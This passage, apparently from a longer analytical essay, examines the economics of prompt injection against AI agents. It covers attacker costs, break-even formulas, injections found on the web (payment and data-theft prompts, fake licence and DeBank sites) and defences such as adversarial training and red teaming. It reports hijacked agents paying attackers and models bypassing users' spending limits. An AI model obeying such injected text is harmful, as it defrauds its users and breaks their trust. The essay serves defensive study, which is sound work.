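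The attacker doesn't even receive that money. To profit, they would have to buy or sell before the agents do, which requires capital and a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena estimate the gain at about $10 per agent, based on assumptions about the market rather than measurements. If the same post fooled 1,000 agents, the attacker would gain about $10,000. The attacker's own trades could also leave a record for investigators.

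The study tested one agent at a time, so predicting that thousands would react together requires assuming that they read the same feed and follow similar rules. If they do, reaching another agent costs nothing, but the value v of each success is so small that the attack would be profitable only with a very large audience or a long campaign. In the study's simulation, repeated false reports had much larger effects, adding $1,309 to the average account when the news was good and subtracting $309 when it was bad. These are the victims' gains and losses, and the attacker would still have to find a way to turn them into income.

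### How long an injection keeps working

A browser patch permanently protects everyone who installs it. The provider of a hosted AI model can protect all its users at once, but the fix may block only some wordings of an injection, so the attacker can look for another that works.

Centralised updates don't help people who run downloaded models on their own computers. A text that hijacks such a model keeps working until the owner replaces the model.

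Nobody seems to have measured how long injections keep working in real use, but tests on successive models show how quickly a collection of them can become less effective. Of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic stopped using an older benchmark because the attacks in it hardly ever worked on Claude models any more.

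New defences around a model can have a similar effect. Damianakis and Psounis took 351 of their successful injections against Qwen and tried each again, unchanged, after adding one of three defences. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked. The tool had no chance to adapt to the defences, so these rates measure how many existing injections survive, not how hard it would be to build new ones.

Several results suggest that attackers can still write new injections that work after a fix. Zenity, for example, quickly bypassed Perplexity's first patch. Retraining a model on known attacks can also leave gaps or even widen them. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates. After that training, the success rate of unfamiliar kinds of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

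Similarly, Damianakis and Psounis note that after Anthropic trained early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in the output of the agent's tools, those versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model nevertheless reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

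The attacker's upkeep depends on the cost r of finding a replacement and the number m of replacements needed each month:

monthly upkeep = r × m.

At the rough estimate of $890 per success against Haiku, an attacker who needs a new injection text every week pays about $3,900 a month. The hypothetical $60,000 browser exploit, which lasted 2.6 months, cost about $23,000 a month. To make injections cost as much, the provider would have to force the attacker to find about 26 new texts a month, almost one a day.

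Providers can also raise r. In Anthropic's coding tests, the same automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, so the number of attempts per success rose from about 14 to 179. The company Gray Swan developed this attacker on earlier models, and one trained on Opus 5 might do better. But if the full difference held, the attacker's upkeep would rise nearly thirteenfold even if the provider blocked texts no faster than before.

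## Whom does it pay to attack when attacks are cheap?

A thief who can find a working injection for a few hundred dollars still has to decide whom to use it on. Until recently, ordinary people were protected from careful attacks because thieves saved those for the few targets who were worth the work. Attacks that reached millions were crude, because they earned too little per person to pay for individual effort. An AI agent can do careful work cheaply, and if the agent is hijacked, someone else pays for it. That could make many more people worth attacking, though the thief still has to turn stolen access into money.

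### Why most people escape targeted attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic precautions. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorted attacks by how their costs grow. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much:

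C(2N) < 2 × C(N).

Spam is the standard example of a scalable attack. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* notes that once a spammer has the equipment, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost. In the profit condition, the marginal cost c is therefore close to zero for a scalable attack and high for a targeted one.

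Herley compared mass attacks with attacks that take effort per victim, using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. At minimum wage, $2,800 would pay for an hour of work on each of 386 victims. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, and a higher success rate can't make up for that. In one experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, only 4.5 times as many.

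A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and must be able to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough for this to work, but that also means few people are worth attacking. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, and any time the attacker spends on the other 98% lowers the return.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) used the same reasoning to explain why bad habits often go unpunished. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attack on a large population has to pay on average, so one that looks easy against a single careless person can lose money when repeated. This protects careless people only while the work for each person stays expensive.

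### The cost of a wasted lead

The attacker also pays for attempts on people who yield nothing. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated these as the attacker's false positives. Suppose a share d of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them ends with money the attacker can keep. Each success brings a net gain G, and each failure costs C. Attacking everyone pays only if

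d × G > (1 − d) × C, or d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

An attacker can try to pick out the best prospects, but this gets harder as they become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. The most profitable strategy succeeds against 8.2% of the population when one person in ten is viable, but only 0.34% when one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold, because finding the remaining viable people would cost more than they are worth.

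Small operators also risk running out of money before their first success. If an attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, the chance of this is about 60% for a thief who starts with $10,000.

This may explain why advance-fee scammers, who promise a stranger a fortune in return for a payment, keep using a story that many people now associate with fraud. In one online collection of their emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but a person has to handle the long correspondence that follows each reply. An implausible story drives away people who would otherwise see through the scam only after using up hours of the scammer's time. Herley argues that a more believable email would attract more replies but earn less. This is a deduction from the model, since scammers don't publish their accounts,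 but it shows how much human labour can shape an attack.

### One sale in twelve million emails

Scalable attacks can be profitable at response rates too low for a targeted attacker to make money. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured those rates from inside Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). They ran eight of the machines that passed orders to the computers sending spam. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, but the researchers changed the links in the orders so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

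One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, Postcard and April Fool, tried to get people to install Storm's own software by passing it off as a greeting card.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
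| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or installations | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The 28 attempted purchases totaled about $2,732 over 26 days. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic and estimated that, at the same rate, the whole botnet could earn around $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam.

It is less clear how much of that was profit. Spam services charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 for a campaign this size, roughly ten times its revenue. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves and paying little more than the cost of maintaining their software. The botnet's owner could therefore profit from a campaign that would lose money for anyone renting the botnet.

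The spammer earns too little per email to afford personalising anything. Herley calculated that even if personal details made people 4.5 times as likely to respond, adding them would pay only if it cost less than $0.00002 per email. To stay under that cost, someone on the minimum wage would have to personalise more than 360,000 emails an hour.

### What personal attention costs now

Language models have made that work cheaper. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used five models to write almost 18,000 spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to their recipients, based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The researchers put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email, but the prices they quote and their measurements for GPT-4 give about $0.012.

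Even $0.002 is a hundred times Herley's limit, so using AI to personalise Storm's pharmacy spam would not have been worthwhile. Account theft can bring in more per victim. If each success is worth $50, an attacker who pays someone for an hour's work on each email needs about one success in seven to break even, while an attacker using a model at 1.2 cents an email needs about one in 4,200.

The researchers didn't send the emails to the people they had profiled, so they don't know whether the emails would achieve that. Instead, they asked 70 volunteers to rate how suspicious emails looked on a scale from 1 to 5. AI-written phishing emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. The volunteers found the AI-written emails slightly less suspicious than genuine office emails, which averaged 3.11 in the same group. But the office emails were more than twenty years old, and all the emails were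 addressed to other people, whereas a real recipient would know whether they had met the supposed sender.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from writing the emails to delivering them. In the Storm study, mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the spam, and filters at the large email providers caught nearly all of what got through. Better writing may help emails get past filters, but the attacker earns nothing from an email that ends up in a spam folder, however little it cost.

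AI can also do the work that follows a break-in. Carlini and colleagues observed in a 2025 paper on making money from exploits that attackers have usually had to choose between attacking many people the same way and attacking a few thoroughly. Ransomware attackers do the same thing to every victim, locking their files and demanding payment, because studying each one would take too long.

Researchers tested whether language models could study victims cheaply, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company. One model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard search tool found. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. Another model worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand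 dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

In another test, a model used a bank's website to send $500 to an account the researchers chose, at a cost of about $3. The bank's extra confirmation step for new recipients would have stopped a real thief. Under Herley's condition, if a success brings in $500 and each failure costs $20 in labour, at least one person in 26 has to be viable for the attack to pay. If each failure costs $3, about one in 168 is enough.

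Cheaper attacks could make it worthwhile to target software that few people use. Carlini and colleagues spent $270 having a model examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and found three serious flaws. That is $90 per flaw, not counting the time they spent checking the model's 54 reports. They judged several of their attacks, including this one, too expensive to be worthwhile in 2025. But they expected prices to keep falling, and noted that one small model was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much.

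### When the victim's agent does the work

In all these tests, the attacker pays for the AI. With an injection, the victim's own agent does the searching, and the victim or the agent's provider pays for the computing. In Zenity's test, a single email led an agent to copy the user's messages, share their files and take over several accounts. The same email could direct another person's agent at whatever accounts that person had. The attack is tailored to each victim, but for each additional victim the attacker pays only to deliver the text.

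The attacker then has much less reason to choose victims carefully. An advance-fee scammer tells an absurd story to avoid spending hours on people who won't pay. An injection that reaches someone with nothing worth stealing wastes none of the attacker's time, so the attacker can send it to everyone.

Variety among victims also protects them less if an agent can work out for itself how to search each user's accounts, because the attacker no longer needs a different attack for each set of accounts. In Herley's example, dividing the viable people in a population into 20 equal groups that each require a different attack cuts the share of them worth attacking from 34% to about 2%. Some variety remains even with agents, because people use different models and give their agents different tasks.

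Failed attempts can still expose an attack. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that scalable attacks are easy to notice, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. When an agent ignores an injection, its provider may find a copy of the text. A thief could therefore save a good injection for wealthy victims, as the owners of zero-days do. But the thief has much less reason to hold back, because replacing a discovered injection costs a few hundred dollars, while a zero-day can be worth millions.

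### A break-even example

Three hypothetical thieves attack the same kind of people. The first buys a Chrome exploit for $3 million, the most that Crowdfense offered sellers in 2024, though someone buying from the broker would probably pay more. The second uses AI to build a full chain for $60,000, slightly more than the estimate for XBOW's second chain, an estimate that excludes the cost of the groundwork. The third spends $1,000 finding an injection, a little more than the rough estimate of $890 for a small hosted model.

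The last two figures are production costs, so the gap between $3 million and $60,000 doesn't show how much AI has saved. The earlier estimate puts the labour cost of building a chain by hand at roughly $384,000 to $1.44 million.

Assume that reaching each person costs one cent, about as much as writing an AI phishing email. Assume also that each thief pays the fixed cost once and that the attack keeps working until it has reached everyone. The success rates and the amounts kept per victim are invented. The number of people each thief has to attack to break even is

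N = F / (q × v − c).

| Success rate q | Kept per success v | Expected margin per person | Bought exploit, $3,000,000 | AI-assisted chain, $60,000 | Injection, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $9.99 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 100 |
| 1% | $100 | $0.99 | 3.03 million | 60,600 | 1,010 |
| 1% | $10 | $0.09 | 33.3 million | 667,000 | 11,100 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $0 | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

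In the last row, the thief wouldn't profit even if the injection were free, because each person brings in one cent on average and costs one cent to reach.

In the other rows, how much the fixed cost matters depends on how many people the thief can reach. In the second row, 1% of attacks succeed and the thief keeps $100 from each success. A thief who can reach only 10,000 people makes $9,900 after running costs, which covers only the injection's fixed cost. With a million people, the thief makes $990,000 after running costs. The bought exploit then loses about $2 million, while the AI-assisted chain earns $930,000 and the injection $989,000.

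For a thief who can reach a million people, replacing the $60,000 chain with a $1,000 injection raises the profit by only about 6%. Banks or shops would erase that gain if they cut what the thief keeps from each victim by $5.90. Cheap attacks therefore make the most difference to small groups, such as the customers of a local bank or the users of an unusual program. Unless some of their members were rich, these groups were safe from expensive exploits because they were too small to repay the fixed cost.

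The example favors the injection by giving it the same success rate as an exploit. Suppose the chain succeeds against 1% of people and the injection against 0.1%, with $100 kept each time. The thief then earns $89,000 from a million people with the injection, less than a tenth of what the chain would earn. The injection is the better choice only if the thief can reach fewer than about 65,600 people. A group that can build chains for $60,000 and reach a large audience may have good reason to keep building them.

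### Is cash-out the real limit?

The example also assumes that the thief can turn every success into money. Herley argues in a 2014 paper that this is often the hardest part of the crime. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on money mules, who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that a bank can't recover. Many mules don't know they are helping a thief. Each is useful for only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits bank theft more than the supply of passwords does.

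Prices in criminal markets around 2010 support this view. Anecdotally, sellers asked less than a cent per dollar in a stolen bank account. Buyers paid about $100 to $180 for control of a thousand computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents per computer. A thief who sold access at that price would lose money in every row of the table except the first, where a 10% success rate would bring in just enough to cover the one-cent running cost.

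The profit calculation can take this limit into account. If a thief can cash out at most K thefts, then

profit = min(N × q, K) × v − F − N × c,

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a thief has 100 mules, each good for two transfers, and keeps $500 per transfer. The most the thief can take is $100,000. At a 1% success rate, attacking 20,000 people is enough, and that costs $200. The profit is $39,800 with the AI-assisted chain and $98,800 with the injection, but the thief takes the same $100,000 from victims either way. Hijacking more agents would only add accounts that the thief can't empty.

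Low costs could still attract more thieves. But those thieves would compete for the same mules, and Herley expected such competition to reduce the value of stolen logins. Cheap injections would then lower the price of stolen accounts more than they increased losses.

This argument is strong for bank accounts but weaker for other kinds of theft. Most of Herley's evidence predates the widespread use of cryptocurrency, which, according to Carlini and colleagues, changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. The thieves who used the Coruna exploit kit targeted cryptocurrency wallets, where no bank can reverse a transfer. Blackmail and ransomware victims send the money themselves, so the criminal may not need a mule. If AI finds better material for blackmail, it could raise v as well as reduce costs, though nobody has measured how many people would pay.

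Fraud controls can also move theft elsewhere. When British shops and cash machines began checking the chips in payment cards, criminals kept cloning the cards but withdrew the money from foreign machines that did not check chips, according to *The Iterated Weakest Link*. A hijacked agent gives thieves other options. In Zenity's test, Atlas helped place an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker. Even then, somebody has to collect and sell the goods, and the shop may cancel the order first.

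Cash-out limits don't protect people from an attacker who wants information. A jealous former partner or a business rival may be after one person's messages, so N is 1 and those messages have to be worth the whole fixed cost. Few private individuals would spend $60,000 on this, but many more could afford $1,000. The attacker would still need the injection to work on that person's agent, and could not make up for a failure by attacking thousands of others.

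## What attacks on agents have been seen so far?

Some criminals have begun trying to hijack agents with injections, as we would expect if $1,000 is enough to find one that works. Researchers have found thousands of web pages with text meant to steer AI systems, including a few that tell an agent to pay money or reveal secrets. But most of the people who planted these texts seem to want to play a joke, promote something or keep AI systems off their websites.

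A planted injection does no harm until an agent reads and obeys it, and even then the attacker may gain nothing of value. Researchers have counted planted injections on a large scale, but they have tested only in laboratories whether agents obey them. Nobody seems to have measured users' losses.

### What people have planted on the web

In April 2026 Google described a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Google first looked for phrases common in known injections. Most matches were on pages that only discuss injections, such as research papers and security blogs, so Google had its Gemini model judge whether each text looked out of place on its page. People then checked the results.

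Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as one that told AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One owner tried to stall AI systems by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's computer. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes prompts that told an AI to collect credentials and email them to the attacker. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and that most of the malicious texts came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

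The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. At that pace it would triple in a year. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet. The table shows what all 15,387 injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

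| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems or spoil their output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
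| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to obtain secrets targeted only the AI system's standing instructions. The other four targeted secrets that a thief might be able to sell. Another 157 injections, listed in the table as disruption, contained commands for actions such as deleting a database.

In the Common Crawl sample, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that opened 50 random pages a day would come across one about every seven years. It would take thousands of years to reach one of the ten pages with injections written to obtain secrets. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can push a page up the search results or post on a site that many agents visit.

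Few people seem to have planted injections on other people's websites. Site operators planted 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had placed on a platform, such as job adverts. Fewer than 2% were in comments or other user posts, although a comment on a popular site is the cheapest form of mass attack.

About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends along with a page. Browsers don't display them, so an agent that works from the displayed page normally wouldn't see the text. Khodayari and colleagues concluded that the main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk.

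Many of the texts were also old. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. A thief whose texts kept getting blocked would have had to replace them. However, the sample includes only injections still online in October 2025, so it doesn't measure how many people had removed.

### Where the scans could not look

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would have missed new wordings and disguised text. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. It doesn't collect private email, calendar invitations or direct messages, which Zenity and Trail of Bits used in several of the laboratory attacks described earlier. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to Common Crawl.

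Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found injections with disguised text, and others that changed dynamically, in its own internet traffic data. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Unit 42 did not estimate how common these injections are. The count by Khodayari and colleagues is therefore a minimum.

### Signs of criminal use

Security companies that searched live websites for attacks have found clearer attempts to make money. Forcepoint found ten injections in April 2026. One told an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, according to Particle News' *researchers confirm 10 live indirect prompt injections targeting ai agents*. Another tried to steer payments to a donation page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says a third may have been a test to find vulnerable systems before a more serious attack.

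Several websites used the same injection templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared templates are weak evidence of organisation because people also copy pranks. In the larger study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one only told the AI to produce random numbers.

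*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. In both, the attackers manipulated search results to bring agents to their sites. In one, they disguised a site as software documentation and told coding agents to fix an error by using cryptocurrency to buy a $3 licence key, which was worthless. In the other, they imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the imitation as genuine.

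The fake DeBank site could work even if the agent handed over nothing. If the agent recommended the site, the user might visit it and fall for an ordinary phishing scam. The injection would then serve the same purpose as a deceptive email, with the advantage that the recommendation came from the user's own assistant.

Criminals can also use injections to protect an attack already under way. In *Adversarial deception* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare reports that in March 2026 its researchers found code on its servers with hidden text meant to mislead the AI that checks for malicious programs. Adding such text costs very little and needs no separate cash-out. If it works, the malicious code stays online for longer.

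*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for prompt injection attacks on AI agents. If the tools sell, the market for injections may be larger than exploit advertisements suggest.

Not everyone who sends agents such text is a criminal. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and the agent's operating instructions. The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A scan could count such a prompt as data theft or bot detection, depending on whether it classified prompts by what they requested or by the sender's stated purpose.

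### Would agents obey these texts?

Khodayari and colleagues tested a random sample of 100 different injections from their collection. They asked 13 language models to summarize each page in four versions, from plain text to the server's full response. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, and small models followed the injection in 8% of plain-text runs. Closed models such as GPT followed it in five of 800 runs.

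These figures include runs in which the page was too long for the model, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to do the task. The models also had no accounts or tools, and most of the injections asked for trivial things. The test shows how models react to real injections that people have planted, but not how often an agent would send money.

Zscaler tested its own agent on the fraudulent sites with 26 different models, and four of them paid for the fake licence key. Two others accepted the fake DeBank site, but none did once Zscaler gave them the real one for comparison. These tests took place in Zscaler's own environment, and neither Mascellino nor Help Net Security describes a payment by a real user's agent.

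The licence scam would need to reach many agents to make much money. If the agents visiting the site were spread evenly over the 26 models and could all pay, four in 26 would pay $3, and the scammer would make an average of 46 cents per agent. Covering the $1,000 fixed cost from the previous section would then take about 2,170 agents. If only one agent in a hundred could pay, it would take about 217,000. A text this simple probably cost far less than $1,000 to write, but the scammer also had to build and promote the site.

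A single $5,000 payment would bring in as much as 1,667 fake licence keys at $3 each. But a user is much more likely to notice and dispute the larger payment, and PayPal may be able to freeze the money. A $3 charge could pass as a normal cost of the task, and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment on the victim's behalf.

### What part did AI play in the Binance theft?

The largest loss connected with an AI tool far exceeds anything these scams could earn. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, describes the scheme as including "a hijacked AI tool", but the published evidence doesn't establish that the hackers used an injection.

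The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team tried to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious advert and downloaded a tampered program instead. Binance replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer, and the interview's coding test contained malware.

On 20 October, the hackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems, according to a Reuters account of Binance's initial report in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that emptied the wallets.

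The tool therefore helped the hackers move from one employee's computer to two more useful ones. Constantin (2026) writes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but in the article's timeline the theft came later and relied on stolen credentials.

Reuters doesn't explain what the hackers did with the tool or mention any injected text. They may have typed commands into it from the engineer's computer, as any employee could, or taken passwords it stored. They may also have planted text for it to read while it worked for someone else. Only the last of these would be an injection, and whether they did it is unknown. Binance's account is preliminary and awaits independent review, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026).

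Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. The other steps were a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. "None of it required a model," Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

Even if the hackers did use an injection, we would learn little from the case about cheap attacks on ordinary people, because the hackers spent five months on a single target. Binance also counted 57 other suspected North Korean threats that it had stopped in 2026. Even if all 57 were comparable attempts, the $3.5 billion not frozen or intercepted by 3 November would average about $60 million per attempt. An attacker who expects that much can pay for months of skilled work and doesn't need a cheap method.

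### Why are most attacks still crude?

Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Copying a published prompt costs almost nothing, so a high fixed cost can't explain why attackers mostly didn't use these prompts. They may have expected AI companies to block published prompts quickly, or thought that a successful attack would earn too little.

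Attackers would earn little if few agents had access to anything valuable. Forcepoint considers a browser AI low-risk if it only summarises pages, but a high-impact target if it can send emails or make payments. The evidence from the web fits this explanation well. Most injections targeted programs that collect or summarise pages, while the licence scam targeted coding agents, which might need to buy something.

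That may be changing, because agents are gaining more access. In August 2026 Binance launched a service that lets AI agents trade from users' accounts, with no built-in limit on losses, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026). Google's scans ended in February, before the launch. Laboratory results suggest that such permissions would attract thieves. In a test by Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' rules and raised spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

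Unreliable results would also discourage attackers. Google observed that, in the past, AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even when hijacked. However, the 1.6% success rate in the test by Khodayari and colleagues comes from crude texts, so it is partly a result of the crudeness it would have to explain. People who could revise their texts did better in the public contest described earlier, at least against the weaker models. Attackers who target many systems can also tolerate a low success rate.

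An attack can also be profitable and still not be worth doing. If A is the profit an attacker could make by spending the same time and money on another crime, an injection has to satisfy

N × (q × v − c) − F > A.

A group that could earn $3,000 a month from injections will ignore them if it can earn $5,000 from phishing. The Binance hackers relied on a fake recruiter and malware for most of their attack. In November 2026 CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments at banks and technology companies, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). In such attacks AI helps the criminal, who doesn't need to hijack the victim's agent. The licence scammers' site used injection against agents and also tried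 to cheat human developers.

More serious attacks may also be happening unseen. A hijacked agent acts from the user's own account and device, so a fraudulent purchase may look normal to a bank or shop. A victim who notices the loss may blame a stolen password. This would explain the lack of known thefts, but not why the injections researchers found were so simple, unless skilled attackers keep theirs off the public web. They have good reason to, because an injection in a private email reaches a logged-in agent and doesn't appear in Common Crawl.

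Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can cut their costs by automating their work with AI. The growing value of agents raises v for injections in particular. Automation is less decisive because it also makes phishing cheaper and so raises A. Attackers would switch to injections only if these became more profitable than the alternatives.

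Few agents have valuable access, and easier crimes are available. On the evidence so far, these are the most convincing explanations for both the lack of interest in free published attacks and the modest goals of the texts on the web. But most of that evidence comes from public pages saved between October 2025 and February 2026, so it can't rule out more serious attacks that were sent through private messages or came later.

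### How to tell the explanations apart

AI companies have some of the missing data, including records that could show how many agents encountered an injection, how many obeyed it and what those agents were permitted to do. If attackers are waiting for valuable targets, injections should become more common soon after a company lets its agents make payments, and should appear where those agents go. If attackers are held back because injections often fail, they should concentrate on the products whose models obey injections most often, even when other agents have access to more money.

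Researchers could also run decoy agents that use invented accounts to browse the web and read email as a real user's agent would. This would reveal injections that websites hide from Common Crawl. If decoys met many sophisticated attacks while scans of public pages kept finding pranks, poor detection would be the better explanation. The decoys would need to resemble real users, because an attacker who targets particular people would ignore one who looked invented.

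Banks and card companies could record whether an agent made each disputed payment. A rise in disputes over agent payments would reveal thefts that victims now blame on stolen passwords. To test whether other crimes pay better than prompt injection, investigators would need the financial records of criminal groups that have tried both injection and phishing. Police sometimes seize such records, but a group that never tried injection would have no figures to compare.

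The $3 licence scam is easier to check. Many cryptocurrencies keep a public record of transactions, so if the scammers used one of them, anyone with their wallet's address could count the payments. But the site also targeted human developers, so an investigator would still have to work out which buyers were agents.

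## How much do model training and filters add to the attacker's cost?

AI companies try to stop agents from obeying injections by training models on examples of attacks, screening the text that agents read, and continually attacking their own products to find weaknesses before attackers do. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what successful attacks on several models cost. Its figures suggest that better training raised the price of a working injection from less than $10 to between $260 and $1,300. An injection at that price is still far cheaper than the $60,000 Chrome exploit chain in the earlier break-even example.

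### Training, screening and constant testing

In adversarial training, a developer puts injections into web pages or emails, has the model work on a user's task, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to finish the task and less likely to obey the injection. The protection is part of the model, so it works in every product that uses the model. But the model learns this protection from examples, so an attack unlike any of them may still succeed.

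A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores how much text looks like an injection. The agent's software blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages, which far outnumber pages with injections. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would block about 1,240 of them for every page that contained an injection.

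OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming, in which the company attacks its own browser agent to find weaknesses. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what works. This attacker could try each injection in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

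When the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent's model on them, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users. The company hopes to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly" but doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Its post gives no success rates from before or after the update.

Google does something similar for Gemini in Workspace, its email and office programs. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that staff collect attacks from human testers, automated tools, public reports and researchers who claim rewards. They generate variants of each attack and use them to retrain the classifiers and Gemini itself. Retraining takes time, so they can first block a known attack with a simple rule. Google then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and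 other programs with and without each new defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but doesn't say by how much.

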